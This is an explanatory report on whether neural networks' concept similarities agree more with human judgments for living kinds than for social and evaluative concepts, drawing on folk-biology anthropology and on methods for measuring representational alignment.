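# Do neural networks match human concepts better for natural kinds than for social ones?

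## Why would agreement be higher for animals than for social categories?

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples, such as photographs for vision models and large amounts of text for language models. As it learns, it comes to treat some things as alike and others as different. Researchers compare these groupings with human judgments of similarity, partly to study the mind and partly to find out whether machines have acquired the concepts that people use. One question is whether the match is closer for natural kinds, such as dogs and oaks, than for social concepts, such as judges and cruelty.

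The reason to expect more agreement on animals than on social categories comes from anthropology. A person asked to sort thirty pictures of birds into piles that belong together will probably put the owls in one pile and the ducks in another, and someone from a different continent would probably make similar piles. Professions can be sorted in more than one reasonable way. One person might put the judge with the soldier because both serve the state, while another might put the judge with the priest because both wear robes and pronounce on right and wrong. Virtues such as courage, thrift and obedience leave even more to the sorter's judgment.

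### Kinds of concept

A concept is a mental grouping that lets a person treat different things as the same sort of thing. A natural kind is a category that people take to reflect structure in the world rather than human interests, such as dog, oak or water. Natural kinds that are plants or animals are called living kinds. An artefact is a thing people make for a purpose, such as a chair or a jacket. Social concepts, such as judge, aunt and citizenship, cover people's roles, groups, relations, interactions and institutions. Evaluative concepts, such as fair, cruel and beautiful, carry a judgment of good or bad.

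Many concepts have both natural and social aspects. Atran (1998), in *Folk biology and the anthropology of science*, remarks that an avocado can be a fruit or a vegetable depending on how someone serves it, although the tree it grew on is a living kind. Kinship has a biological basis and a social structure built on it. Many people think of race as a natural kind, yet societies draw racial boundaries in different places.

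Even "human" is an awkward category, because groups differ in how sharply they separate humans from other animals. Atran holds that no culture has a category that includes humans and animals without distinction unless it has been exposed to Aristotle. *The Native Mind*, by the psychologist Douglas Medin and Atran, describes a task in which children learn that one animal has an unfamiliar substance inside it and then say which other things have it too. Rural Wisconsin children from the majority culture often denied that people had the animal's substance, explaining that people are not animals. Children of the Menominee, a Native American people in the same state whose origin story has humans descend from the bear, showed no reliable asymmetry between humans and other animals.

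A neural network encodes each image, word or sentence as a long list of numbers, called a representation or embedding. If the lists for "robin" and "sparrow" are close to each other and far from the list for "tractor", the network represents the two birds as similar. Researchers can therefore make a table of how similar each pair of items is in the network and compare it with a table of how similar people judge them to be.

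### What anthropologists found about plants and animals

Folk biology is how ordinary people classify and reason about plants and animals. Atran's central claim is that folk taxonomies vary less across cultures than the ways people assemble cosmologies, materials or social groups.

Part of the evidence comes from how people classify living things. The anthropologist Brent Berlin described a small set of ranks that recur in folk classifications around the world. The highest rank is the folk kingdom (plant or animal), followed by a handful of life forms such as tree, bird and fish. The next rank, generic species (oak, robin, shark), has by far the most members, and people divide some of these further into folk specifics (white oak) and varietals (swamp white oak). Artefacts also form hierarchies, since a chair is furniture and a car is a vehicle. But Atran argues that these hierarchies have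 no ranks, so chair and car do not share a level the way oak and robin do.

Berlin reached this view by reversing an earlier one. In 1966, as the anthropologist Boster recounts in *Categories and Cognitive Anthropology*, Berlin, Breedlove and Raven compared 200 plant categories of the Tzeltal Maya of Mexico with botanical species, choosing only categories that contained no smaller ones. Of these, 41 per cent lumped several species together, 34 per cent matched one species exactly and 25 per cent split a single species. They concluded that Tzeltal categories bore no predictable relation to botanical ones. By 1973 they had reversed that conclusion on essentially the same data, because they had changed the unit of comparison. They had first counted sweet corn, popcorn and dent corn as three mismatches with one species, but now treated them as subdivisions of a generic category, corn, which matches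 the species. Later comparisons of minds or machines need care on this point, because the amount of agreement a researcher finds depends on the level of category compared.

Boster's own studies avoided the problem by not assuming that everyone in a society uses the same names. He, Berlin and O'Neill asked people from two Jívaro groups in the Peruvian Amazon, the Awajún and Wambis, to name bird specimens. Pairs of specimens that informants often gave the same name tended to be close relatives in the scientific classification. The correspondence was stronger for non-passerines, such as hawks, toucans and woodpeckers, than for passerines, or songbirds, whose species diverged more recently.

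The Jívaro know their birds well, and close study might lead anyone to the same groupings, so Boster gave some of the same specimens to American undergraduates who had no zoological training and did not know South American birds. The students sorted fifteen passerines and fifteen non-passerines, chosen so that the two sets' scientific trees had the same shape. The students, the Jívaro and the scientists agreed to a considerable extent, and again they agreed more on the non-passerines.

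Boster argues that people who don't know a bird can agree with people who hunt it because of how evolution distributes features. Suppose first that 64 categories differ in only six independent yes-or-no features (2^6 = 64). Knowing one feature of a thing wouldn't help anyone predict the other five, and people who sorted by different features would get different piles. Now suppose that 64 species descend from one ancestor by successive splits, and that each split adds a feature that distinguishes its two branches. That takes 63 splits and so 63 features. These features are correlated, because a species with the mark of a late branch must also have the marks of every earlier branch that led to it. In general, N independent two-way features yield 2^N categories, while N features in a tree yield only N + 1. Living things therefore have many redundant features, so people can sort by different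 ones and still get similar piles.

The redundancy means that people can agree without attending to the same feature. Boster imagines three informants who compare a gull, a jay and a cardinal. One looks at the feet, one at the beak and one at the crest, and all three set the gull apart. To test whether this explained the results, he and the anthropologist Roy D'Andrade took sixteen measurements of size and colour from the specimens and identified the features that best accounted for each group's classification. The groups relied on the same features as one another, and all switched to a different set between passerines and non-passerines. Agreement about birds thus seems to come from both correlated features in the birds and similar habits of attention in the people.

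Being natural is not enough to produce this. Soil is natural, but its texture and colour vary smoothly and more or less independently, so it doesn't fall into clusters. Scientists could distinguish a vast number of soils, but the K'ekchi Maya corn farmers with whom Boster worked classified them according to their own interests, mainly as good earth or bad earth.

### Mammals, expertise and the limits of agreement

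The best-known direct comparison of two cultures comes from Alejandro López, Atran, Medin and colleagues. Twelve Itza' Maya from the Guatemalan lowlands and twelve students from rural Michigan sorted name cards for the mammals of their own region, about forty per region. The students grouped animals that "go together by nature", while the Itza' grouped companions of the same natural lineage. Participants merged their piles step by step until they wanted to stop, then subdivided their original piles. The researchers measured the distance between two animals by the point at which they first shared a pile. After checking statistically that each group had a common underlying pattern, they averaged the participants' sorting trees within each group and compared the averages with each other and with an evolutionary taxonomy.

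Atran reports substantial agreement in all three comparisons. The folk trees came closest to the scientific one at about the level of the family, where groups such as cats and dogs are still easy to picture. Both the Maya and the students departed from science by putting the cat family next to the dog family, apparently because both contain large, fierce predators, although each has nearer relatives among the other carnivores. They also grouped the opossum with skunks and porcupines, which it resembles, although it is the only local marsupial and belongs in a subclass by itself. A machine that recovered the true evolutionary tree would therefore match biology but disagree with both groups of people about the opossum.

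The two cultures classified some other animals differently. The Itza' grouped monkeys, squirrels and raccoons together as tree-dwelling animals, and the same cluster appeared when they described which animals interact with which forest plants. They classed bats as birds. The Michigan students knew from school that bats are mammals and grouped them with rats.

Later work gave stronger evidence that experience plays a role. Medin and Atran describe a study in which Itza' Maya, American bird watchers and American novices sorted pictures of 104 birds from the Chicago area and 104 from lowland Guatemala. The researchers then correlated the distances between birds in each group's sorting with the distances in a scientific taxonomy. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 would mean no relation.

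| Who sorted the pictures | Chicago-area birds | Guatemalan birds |
|---|---|---|
| American novices | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Itza' Maya | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| American bird watchers | 0.60 | 0.70 |

All three groups shared a statistical consensus, but the novices' figures are low. Medin and Atran take them as evidence that the structure of nature is much less transparent than Boster and his colleagues had suggested, or at least that it is not transparent in pictures. That qualification matters here because a vision model has only pictures. Boster's students sorted actual specimens, and far fewer of them. Experts also seem to learn what to look for. In a study by Johnson and Mervis, fish experts sorted birds in a way that was closer to taxonomists' than novices did.

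Culture also affects which animals count as good examples. The Itza' consider the jaguar, the mountain lion and the tapir the truest mammals, while American students treated squirrels and raccoons as more typical mammals than bobcats. *Naming the animals that come to mind* (2010), a study of the animals that people from different cultures list when asked, also found that people share a representation of animals but that culture plays a role. The anthropology therefore supports high agreement about living kinds, but it leaves open which people a neural network should agree with. The undergraduates who often serve as participants in psychology experiments know unusually little about living kinds.

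### Cups, jars and brothers

The evidence for artefacts comes mostly from names. Malt and Majid (2013), in *How thought is mapped into words*, review studies in which speakers of different languages label the same objects. For plants, they cite Berlin's finding that about 60 per cent of the groupings named by the Tzeltal and the Aguaruna (Awajún) corresponded closely to botanists' species. By contrast, speakers of different languages divided the same eleven drinking vessels differently. English speakers separated cups from glasses, Hebrew speakers separated coffee and tea cups from everything else, and Japanese speakers divided the vessels three ways, with a separate name for the wine glass.

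Names for bottles, jars and other household containers also varied across English, Spanish and Mandarin, and even between the Dutch and French of Belgium, whose speakers largely share a culture. But the variation had limits, since all nineteen objects that English speakers called jars fell under a single term in Spanish and a single term in Mandarin. When people sorted the containers by similarity, some, including the jars, formed distinct clusters, while others spread out almost continuously. Malt and Majid conclude that names tend to follow the gaps between clusters, and that there are fewer such gaps among containers than among plants and animals. History and grammar then have more room to influence the names. Spanish speakers, for instance, can coin a container name by adding a suffix to a word for its contents, as in *talquera*, a talcum-powder dispenser.

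These studies are hard to compare with the folk-biology ones, because much of the best evidence for agreement about animals comes from sorting, while much of the evidence for disagreement about artefacts comes from naming. Two people may name a vessel differently and still agree on which vessels resemble it. Malt and colleagues argue in *Where are the Concepts?* that words cannot be a direct route to general-purpose concepts, because languages divide up the world so differently. The gap between the two domains may therefore be smaller than it looks. Researchers have since used embeddings to compare word meanings across many languages, which allows the same measure for every domain.

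Social categories also vary less across languages than they could. Nerlove and Romney, whose work Boster reviews, counted the possible systems of words for siblings. A term can depend on the speaker's sex, the sibling's sex and which of the two is older, so there are eight types of sibling and 4,140 ways to group them under names. English has two words, which depend only on the sibling's sex. In Awajún, a man calls his brother *yatsu*, a woman calls her sister *kai*, and both call a sibling of the opposite sex *uma*. Across 245 societies, Nerlove and Romney found only twelve systems that occurred regularly, with a few outliers. About a tenth of the societies used the English type.

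Biology constrains kinship terms more than most social concepts, since everyone has a mother and a father. Boster compares the influence of reproduction on kin terms to that of a musical scale on melodies, which restricts them but still allows enormous variety. Professions, institutions and virtues lack even that constraint, so one would expect less agreement on them than on living kinds. This is partly a guess, because people in the studies above sorted animals and household containers, but not professions, institutions or virtues.

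### From people to machines

The folk-biology prediction is that neural networks and people agree most on living kinds, less on artefacts and least on social and evaluative concepts. This is an inference from the anthropology of Berlin, Boster and Atran, who were writing about people. Extending it to machines needs a separate argument, which runs roughly as follows.

1. The features of living things come in clusters, because descent ties them together.
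2. Human senses and habits of attention are much the same everywhere, and they pick up these clusters. People who have never met therefore sort birds in similar ways.
3. A network that has to recognise or describe many things does better if it exploits the same clusters, since one feature then predicts many others. The clusters are present in photographs of animals and, less directly, in text about them.
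4. Networks and people should therefore arrive at similar categories of living things without copying one another. Artefacts have looser clusters, so local convention matters more. With social and evaluative concepts convention does most of the work, and a learner that has not absorbed the convention has little else to go on.

The third step is a more cautious version of what AI alignment researchers call the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that many different learners converge on the same concepts because of how the world is structured.

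Whether the third step holds depends on who is right in an old disagreement about the second. As Medin and Waxman describe it, Berlin thinks agreement across cultures reflects patterns in nature, where some categories stand out to any observer. If so, a network that sees enough animals should find those categories too. Atran thinks the agreement may reflect universal properties of the human mind, in which case some of it comes from an evolved faculty that networks have not inherited.

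Atran's strongest evidence comes from experiments on inference. Itza' and American participants learned that all members of one category had some property, such as susceptibility to a disease, and judged whether all members of a broader category had it too. Both groups were confident in generalising up to the level of the generic species, such as from white oaks to oaks, but much less confident in going beyond it, such as from oaks to trees. The Americans showed this pattern even though most of them knew very little about oaks, and even though American students in earlier experiments had found it easier to recognise and describe things at the level of "tree". Atran infers that people expect nature to divide at the level of the generic species, regardless of how things look to them. That is a reasonable conclusion about how people reason, but it bears less on similarity judgments, such as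 whether a robin is more like a sparrow than like a duck, and researchers usually compare a network's representations with judgments of that kind.

Colour suggests that shared perception alone can produce agreement. Wavelengths vary continuously, with no gaps between colours, yet in a survey of 110 unwritten languages the best examples of colour terms clustered together. The cause is unsettled, but if it lies in human vision, a neural network would match people on colour only to the extent that something in its training reflected human vision.

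The argument also implies that the labels "natural" and "social" stand in for how sharply the features cluster. If so, a model should match people better on hawks and toucans than on songbirds, and badly on soils. It might do well on some human activities. Malt and Majid describe a study in which speakers of English, Dutch, Spanish and Japanese named the movements of a person on a treadmill. Human gait changes abruptly from walking to running as speed rises, and speakers of all four languages switched verbs at that point.

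There is a good case for predicting the opposite for language models. They learn from text, and people write constantly about who married whom, who deserved what and who behaved badly. Language models can learn social conventions because their training text shows people using them. If this is right, they should do well on social and evaluative meaning, and may do worse on living kinds, which cluster by shapes and colours that writers seldom describe.

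Some folk-biology research supports the rival explanation. Medin and Atran report that Wolff, Medin and Pankratz examined written sources from the sixteenth to the twentieth century in the *Oxford English Dictionary*. Between the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, use of the word "tree" fell by 26 per cent and use of more specific words such as "oak" and "maple" fell by 50 per cent, while words such as "furniture" and "clothes" became more common. They did not count social words, so the figures are evidence only of a decline in writing about living things. According to Boster, Gatewood found that American college students often know "maple", "oak" and "elm" as names of trees but cannot pick out an example of any of them. A model trained on text by such writers would learn little about elms except that they are trees.

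The two predictions conflict mainly for language models. For vision models, both imply higher agreement for animals, because a photograph of a heron shows most of what people use to classify herons, while a photograph of a judge may show a robe but not the legal role that makes someone a judge.

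## How is agreement between a model and people measured?

To test these predictions, researchers need a number for how closely a model and people agree, and it must work for social kinds such as judges as well as natural kinds such as herons. They measure representational alignment, the degree to which two systems treat the same things as similar and different. A brain and a neural network have no matching parts, so researchers can't directly compare a person's concept of a heron with a network's. Instead, they compare how similar different things are to each other for the person and for the network. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, credit an early version of this approach to the psychologists Shepard and Chipman in 1970.

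### How people give their judgments

The simplest method is to ask for ratings of pairs of items. *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Ogg, Bose and colleagues, 2024) reused ratings from eight people who had moved a slider to show how related two words were. Each person rated all 2,211 pairs from a set of 67 words. Rating every pair is impractical for large sets, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of items. A set of 1,854 objects has about 1.7 million pairs. People may also use the scale differently, so that one person's 30 means the same as another's 50.

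In the multi-arrangement task, participants drag pictures around a screen until the distances between them reflect how alike they are. This is quicker because placing one picture sets its distance from all the others, so an arrangement of 118 pictures yields 6,903 distances. But a screen has only two dimensions, so someone who uses left and right for size, and up and down for whether a thing is alive, has no direction left for how dangerous it is.

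In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three items and picks the one least like the other two. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* that people doing this task don't have to interpret a scale or put a number on similarity. But each answer gives little information, and 1,854 objects make about a billion triplets. Researchers therefore collect answers for a sample of triplets and fit an embedding to them, which gives each item a list of numbers so that items people kept together end up close. They can then use the embedding to calculate the similarity of every pair, including pairs that nobody judged. In a variant of the task, people see a reference item and choose which of two others is more like it.

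For familiar objects, the choice of method seems to matter little. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) compared three measures of how people relate fifteen reptiles and amphibians and fifteen tools. Dutch-speaking Belgians listed each item's features, while Americans chose which items were more similar to a reference item and rated the similarity of pairs. The distances between items under one method accounted for between 72 and 96 per cent of the variation in distances under another. However, much of that agreement could come from how different the animals are from the tools, and the set contained no social concepts.

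### Getting an answer from a model's vectors

The list of numbers that represents a picture or word is a vector. Researchers usually measure the similarity of two vectors, x and y, by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides by the vectors' lengths, so only their directions affect the result. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

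Researchers find a model's odd one out by computing the similarity of each pair in a triplet and taking the item left out of the most similar pair. Suppose the similarities are 0.80 for cat and dog, 0.30 for cat and judge, and 0.35 for dog and judge. Cat and dog are the most similar pair, so judge is the odd one out. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of human answers that the model's choices match, and guessing would match a third of them.

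This rule treats a narrow win the same as a landslide. A softmax version gives each pair a probability of being the pair that stays together. For items i, j and k with similarities S:

P(i and j stay together) = exp(S_ij) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)]

For cat and dog this comes to 2.23 / (2.23 + 1.35 + 1.42), or about 0.45, while the other two pairs get 0.27 and 0.28. The probability is low for such a clear case because cosines cannot exceed 1, which keeps the probabilities close together. Multiplying all three similarities by ten would leave the choice unchanged but raise its probability to 0.98. The probabilities therefore mean little until researchers have set the scale, for instance by fitting it to human answers.

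A linear probe takes this fitting further. A network may hold the information that people use but give it little weight, as when it encodes whether a thing is alive but encodes the colour of the background much more strongly. The probe multiplies every vector by the same matrix W, which stretches some directions and shrinks others, so that similarity becomes S_ij = (Wx_i) · (Wx_j). Researchers choose the W that minimises this quantity over n human answers:

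−(1/n) Σ log P(the pair that people kept together) + λ‖W‖²

The first part falls as the model gives more probability to people's actual choices. The second part penalises large entries in W, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise the answers, and λ sets the penalty's strength. In the 2022 study, Muttenthaler and colleagues tested each probe on objects they had not used to fit it. A score without a probe reflects the network's own weighting of its features, and adding a probe shows how much of the human pattern a reweighting can recover. Since W comes from human answers about particular items, a probe fitted to objects may improve agreement more for other objects than for social scenes.

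When there is a human similarity for every pair, researchers can compare whole tables by representational similarity analysis (RSA). They list the entries above the diagonal of each table, so that each pair counts once, and correlate the two lists:

RSA score = corr(S_model(i, j), S_human(i, j)), over all pairs with i < j

*What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) uses distances (1 minus the cosine) and the Spearman correlation, which depends only on rank order. Suppose people rate the similarity of cat and dog 9 out of 10, cat and judge 2, and dog and judge 1. "Judge" is the odd one out for both people and the model above, so the model's odd-one-out accuracy is perfect. But the model's similarity is higher for dog and judge than for cat and judge, the reverse of people's ratings, so the Spearman correlation is only 0.5. An accuracy from one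 study therefore can't be compared directly with a correlation from another.

### Asking the model

Researchers can also give language models the same test as people. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave each of 77 models about 35,000 questions covering 128 objects, such as lion and banjo. Each prompt named a reference item, asked which of two others was most similar to it and told the model to reply with only that item's name. They chose prompting because no general rule exists for finding the part of a model that holds its knowledge of meaning, so it is hard to compare internal vectors fairly across model families.

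Ogg and colleagues prompted GPT-4o and other models for ratings from 0 to 100, because companies often give no access to the internals of their models. To imitate a group of participants, they ran many of the tests under 24 invented identities, made by combining surnames with titles such as "Dr." The models matched the human average better than they matched any individual, and none reproduced the variation among people.

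### The human ceiling

That variation limits how well any model can do. If 60 per cent of people pick the judge as the odd one out and 40 per cent pick the cat, a model that picks the judge matches only 60 per cent of the answers. The highest score a model could reach given this variation is the human ceiling, often called the noise ceiling. For photographs from THINGS, a collection of everyday objects, researchers gathered 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets and put the ceiling at 67.22 per cent. Guessing would score about 33 per cent, so a model that scores 60 per cent on these triplets is nearly four-fifths of the way from chance to the ceiling.

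In RSA, researchers estimate the ceiling by correlating each participant's table with the group's average, which stands in for the best possible model. Including the participant in the average gives an upper bound, and leaving the participant out gives a lower one. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) uses similar bounds for judgments of faces, since a model that gives everyone the same ranking cannot match people who differ. The upper bound is too high when data are poor. According to *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026), it approaches 1/√n for n participants (0.22 for 20) even if their answers are pure noise. If a model scores below the ceiling, a better model is possible. If it reaches a low ceiling, better human data may be needed, as *Topological Representational Similarity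 Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) notes.

Researchers can also correct the score itself. They split the raters at random into two halves, average the ratings in each half and correlate the averages. Each half has only half the raters, so this understates the reliability of the full group. The Spearman–Brown formula makes up the difference:

reliability of the larger group = n r / (1 + (n − 1) r)

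Here r is the reliability of the smaller group and n is how many times larger the full group is, so n is 2 for split halves. In classical test theory, the average rating correlates with the unobserved true values at the square root of its reliability, a result that *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses to set its ceiling. Even a perfect model could score no higher than that on average, so dividing by the square root estimates the score with unlimited raters:

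corrected r = observed r / √(human reliability)

*Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* applies the formula to brain recordings. The two halves of the group correlated at 0.578, which implies a reliability of 0.732 for the whole group. Correcting for this reliability raised a vision model's score from 0.390 to 0.456.

Correcting for unreliability in the human data can reverse a ranking. For example, a model might correlate with people at 0.45 for animals and 0.36 for social roles, which appears to support the folk-biology prediction. If the human data have a reliability of 0.9 for animals and 0.5 for social roles, the corrected correlations are 0.47 and 0.51, so the model now matches people better on social roles. The raw correlations measure how well the model predicts the ratings that researchers collected, while the corrected ones estimate how well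 it predicts what the raters had in common.

The reliability of an average rating also depends on how many people rated each item. In *SCRIBE* (2026), reaching a reliability of 0.90 would take about 14 raters per item when people judged items out of context, and 25 to 29 when they judged them in context. Two domains can therefore have equally reliable averages even if individuals agree much less in one of them, as long as that domain has more raters per item.

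A harder problem is that the correction treats all disagreement between people as noise. Some people group the judge with the soldier and others with the priest, and both groupings may be carefully thought out and stable. The average of the two may then match nobody's concept, however many raters there are. Prompted models also add noise if their answers vary from run to run, while a fixed model produces the same vector for a given picture every time.

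### Within one category or across several

Scores also depend on how different the items are. Suresh and colleagues used thirty reptiles, amphibians and tools, which make 435 pairs, and 225 of those pair an animal with a tool. The similarity judgments of a model that could only tell animals from tools would correlate well with people's on the full set, but the model could not predict which reptiles people find alike. Correlations therefore tend to be higher for mixed sets than for a single category, even when the model is equally good at fine distinctions in both.

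In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) compared how people and models pick the odd one out of three photographs. People agreed with one another 61.92 per cent of the time when the images came from broadly different categories, 65.92 per cent when they came from the same category and 89.21 per cent when they tested the boundary between categories. An image classifier called ViT-B scored 36 per cent across broad categories, barely better than guessing, and 46 per cent within a category. At category boundaries, classifiers and models trained to match images with their captions scored between 82 and 94 per cent, while a model trained to write captions scored 70 per cent. A study that tested animals at category boundaries and professions within a single category could therefore find a large advantage for animals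 even if the kind of concept made no difference. Berlin's comparison of Tzeltal and botanical categories similarly gave a different result when he changed the level at which he counted.

After further training on simulated human judgments, some models in the same study scored 66 to 69 per cent across broad categories, while people agreed with one another 62 per cent of the time. Models can exceed the human figure because the study scored them against the majority's answer, which is more stable than one person's. Agreement between individuals is therefore a useful benchmark but not a strict limit for a model scored in this way.

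### Is there such a thing as similarity?

All these measures require that two things have a degree of similarity. The philosopher Nelson Goodman denied this in 1972, arguing that similarity depends on which properties count and how much. His example was luggage at an airport, where a spectator may notice shape and colour, but a pilot cares more about weight and a passenger about destination. On this view, the question of how similar a judge and a priest are has no answer until someone specifies in what respect.

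*Similarity After Goodman* (2011) argues that the critique has valuable insights but doesn't justify dismissing similarity, since later psychological theories can accommodate them. There is also a practical reply for this report's question. People who agree without being told which respect to use must have settled on similar ones, and the human ceiling shows how often that happens. If they do so more readily for birds than for professions, that difference is part of what the folk-biology prediction covers.

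In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky objected more specifically that human judgments of similarity need not follow the rules that distances do. Distances in a space are symmetric, and they obey the triangle inequality, which means that if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be very far from C. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017) explains that cosine similarity is also symmetric and obeys a version of this inequality. A judge is like a soldier because both serve the state, and like a priest because both wear robes, but that does not make soldiers much like priests. People also judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea.

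Tversky proposed to compare sets of features instead. *Tversky Neural Networks* (2025), which adapts the idea for machine learning, gives the formula as:

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

A and B are the sets of features of a and b, and f measures how much a set of features matters. Shared features raise the similarity of a to b, while features that only one of them has lower it. Suppose f counts features, and people know four that North Korea and China share, two that only North Korea has and six that only China has. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the similarity of North Korea to China is 4 − 1 − 0.6 = 2.4, while that of China to North Korea is 4 − 3 − 0.2 = 0.8. Common methods miss such asymmetries. In the word ratings that Ogg and colleagues reused, for instance, each person saw each pair in only one order.

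Context can also change how people rank similarities. Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt (1997), in *Similarity in context*, found reliable cases in which people judged a target more similar to A than to B, more similar to B than to C, and more similar to C than to A. Similarities computed from a fixed set of vectors cannot form such a cycle.

The evidence is weaker for one of Tversky's context effects, the diagnosticity principle. It holds that people cluster a set of items by the features that best divide it, and then see items within a cluster as more alike. In *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, Evers and Lakens (2014) ran two preregistered replications. They reproduced an average effect of 4.75 per cent, but found no sign of any remaining effect of diagnosticity (0.41 per cent, not statistically significant). FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its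 entry *Features of similarity*.

One way to keep the geometry is to let it change with context. The psychologist Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances can match human judgments very well if each context has its own weights for the dimensions. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, applied a similar idea to vision models. They trained a small network to turn a context image c into a matrix A_c, which reweights the similarity of images i and j:

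S(i, j given c) = x_i · (A_c x_j)

In their example, the triplet is a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. Without context, the cart and the canoe go together as vehicles, and the dog is the odd one out. When the context image shows a deer, the cart goes with the dog because the cart includes a horse, and the canoe becomes the odd one out, as it did for people. Taking account of context helped all six vision models they tried, improving odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15 per cent.

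The human data, however, came from a different task, in which participants chose the two images most similar to a central one. The researchers treated an image that a participant had not chosen as the odd one out. The context image therefore helped to define the right answer, which probably makes context look more important than it is in an ordinary triplet. The similarities are also still symmetric, so the method does not address the case of North Korea and China. It does show that a poor score can come from fixed weights rather than missing information. Fixed weights may lower scores more for social concepts, if people compare those concepts in more varied respects.

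### When a model's answers and its vectors disagree

Prompting avoids some of these limits, because a model can give different answers to "how similar is A to B?" and "how similar is B to A?" *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models* (2024) found that language models' similarity ratings for pairs of countries changed with the order of the names, although not always significantly. But a model's answers may not match the similarities between its internal vectors.

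*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) gave eight language models two tasks using 5,000 English nouns. In one, the model picked the two words most related to a given word from a list of sixteen. In the other, it produced five associations of its own. The researchers built a similarity table from each set of answers and compared it with the model's internal vectors using representational similarity analysis (RSA). The correlation averaged 0.43 for choices from a list and 0.18 for free associations. By comparison, a model's vectors correlated at 0.74 with the average of the other models' vectors.

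Part of the gap is statistical, because people can answer a free-association task with almost any word. Two related words may therefore share few responses, which makes the resulting table noisy. The gap between the tasks was about 0.3 for nouns about thought and feeling, but 0.15 for animals and plants. A researcher who relied on free association could therefore underestimate how well a model organises abstract concepts relative to living kinds.

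The measured agreement also depends on which vectors are used. A language model computes a word's vector from the surrounding text, and each layer produces a different one. When Schiekiera and colleagues averaged a word's vectors over fifty ordinary sentences, the correlation with choices from a list was 0.35, compared with 0.46 when the word appeared in the task's instructions. The best-matching layer also moved from about a third of the way through the network to nearly three-quarters.

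A model's answers to different prompts can also conflict. Suresh and colleagues compared GPT-3, a model from 2020, with people. Similarities based on the features GPT-3 attributed to each item accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in similarities based on human feature lists. When GPT-3 rated the similarity of pairs directly, its ratings accounted for only 51 per cent of the variation in people's ratings, and for less than half of the variation in similarities based on its own answers to the other tasks.

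For social concepts, a model's answers can also differ from its vectors because developers train models to be careful about what they say. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a word-matching test in which GPT-4 often paired the name Julia with "home", "parent" and "wedding", and Ben with "office", "management" and "salary". Yet when researchers asked it directly whether women are poor at management, it answered cautiously and advised against stereotyping. Developers have little reason to train such caution into answers about oaks or herons, so prompting may distort scores for social concepts more than scores for living kinds.

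## Do people agree with one another more about natural kinds?

If people disagree more about social concepts than about animals, the human ceiling will be lower for social concepts, and a model may score lower on them even if it has learned both equally well. The cross-cultural studies of animal sorting mostly compared group averages, which don't show how much individuals within a group differ. A few researchers have since measured that variation among people who use the same language, and their results only partly support the folk-biology prediction.

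### Finches and politicians

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, recruited 1,799 people in the United States. Half compared ten animals, including a finch and a whale, and half compared ten politicians, including Abraham Lincoln and Donald Trump. Each participant had one target, such as the finch, and saw all 36 pairs of the other nine animals or politicians. For each pair, they chose the one more like the target and estimated how many people out of 100 would agree. Participants saw every question twice and gave the same answer 88 per cent of the time, so few of them can have been answering at random.

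The researchers then estimated how many versions of each concept the participants held. Their statistical model groups participants who tend to answer alike into clusters. Giving each participant a separate cluster would explain every answer, so the model favours few clusters and adds one only if the answers justify it. It also allows for some inconsistency by assuming that two members of a cluster agree on a question about 88 per cent of the time, which is how often one person gives the same answer when asked twice. A few stray answers are therefore not enough to create a new version of "finch".

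With about 100 people per concept, the model found 5 to 13 versions of each animal and 9 to 19 of each politician. A sample of that size will miss rare versions, so Marti and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet caught. Its basic form is:

total versions ≈ versions observed + ((n − 1) / n) × f₁² / (2f₂)

Here n is the number of people, f₁ is the number of versions that only one person holds, and f₂ is the number that exactly two people hold. If 100 people hold ten versions between them, with four held by one person each and two held by two people each, the estimate is 10 + 0.99 × 16/4, or about 14. A refinement of this formula gave roughly 5 to 50 versions per concept in the wider population, again with more versions for politicians.

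Counting the versions of a concept can exaggerate disagreement, because most of them may be rare. A better measure is the chance that two random people hold the same version, which is the sum of the squared shares of people holding each version. If 80 per cent of people hold one version and 10 per cent hold each of two others, the chance is 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01, or 66 per cent. It ranged from 14 to 70 per cent for animals and from 13 to 33 per cent for politicians. People therefore share some animal concepts far more widely than any of the politician concepts, but they agree about as little on the least shared animal as on the least shared politician.

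In the raw answers, however, agreement between participants did not differ significantly between animals and politicians. It averaged 50 per cent and ranged from 33 to 62 per cent across concepts. Marti and colleagues take this to mean that two people are as likely to disagree as to agree on a typical question. That can't be quite right, because each question had only two answers. If a share p of people choose the first answer, two random people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never less than one half. The figure of 33 per cent must come from some other measure, so it is hard to interpret as a level of agreement. The comparison between domains is still a reason to doubt that the difference is large. It is compatible with the clustering result, because the clusters depend on whether the same people disagree across many questions, as well as on how often people disagree.

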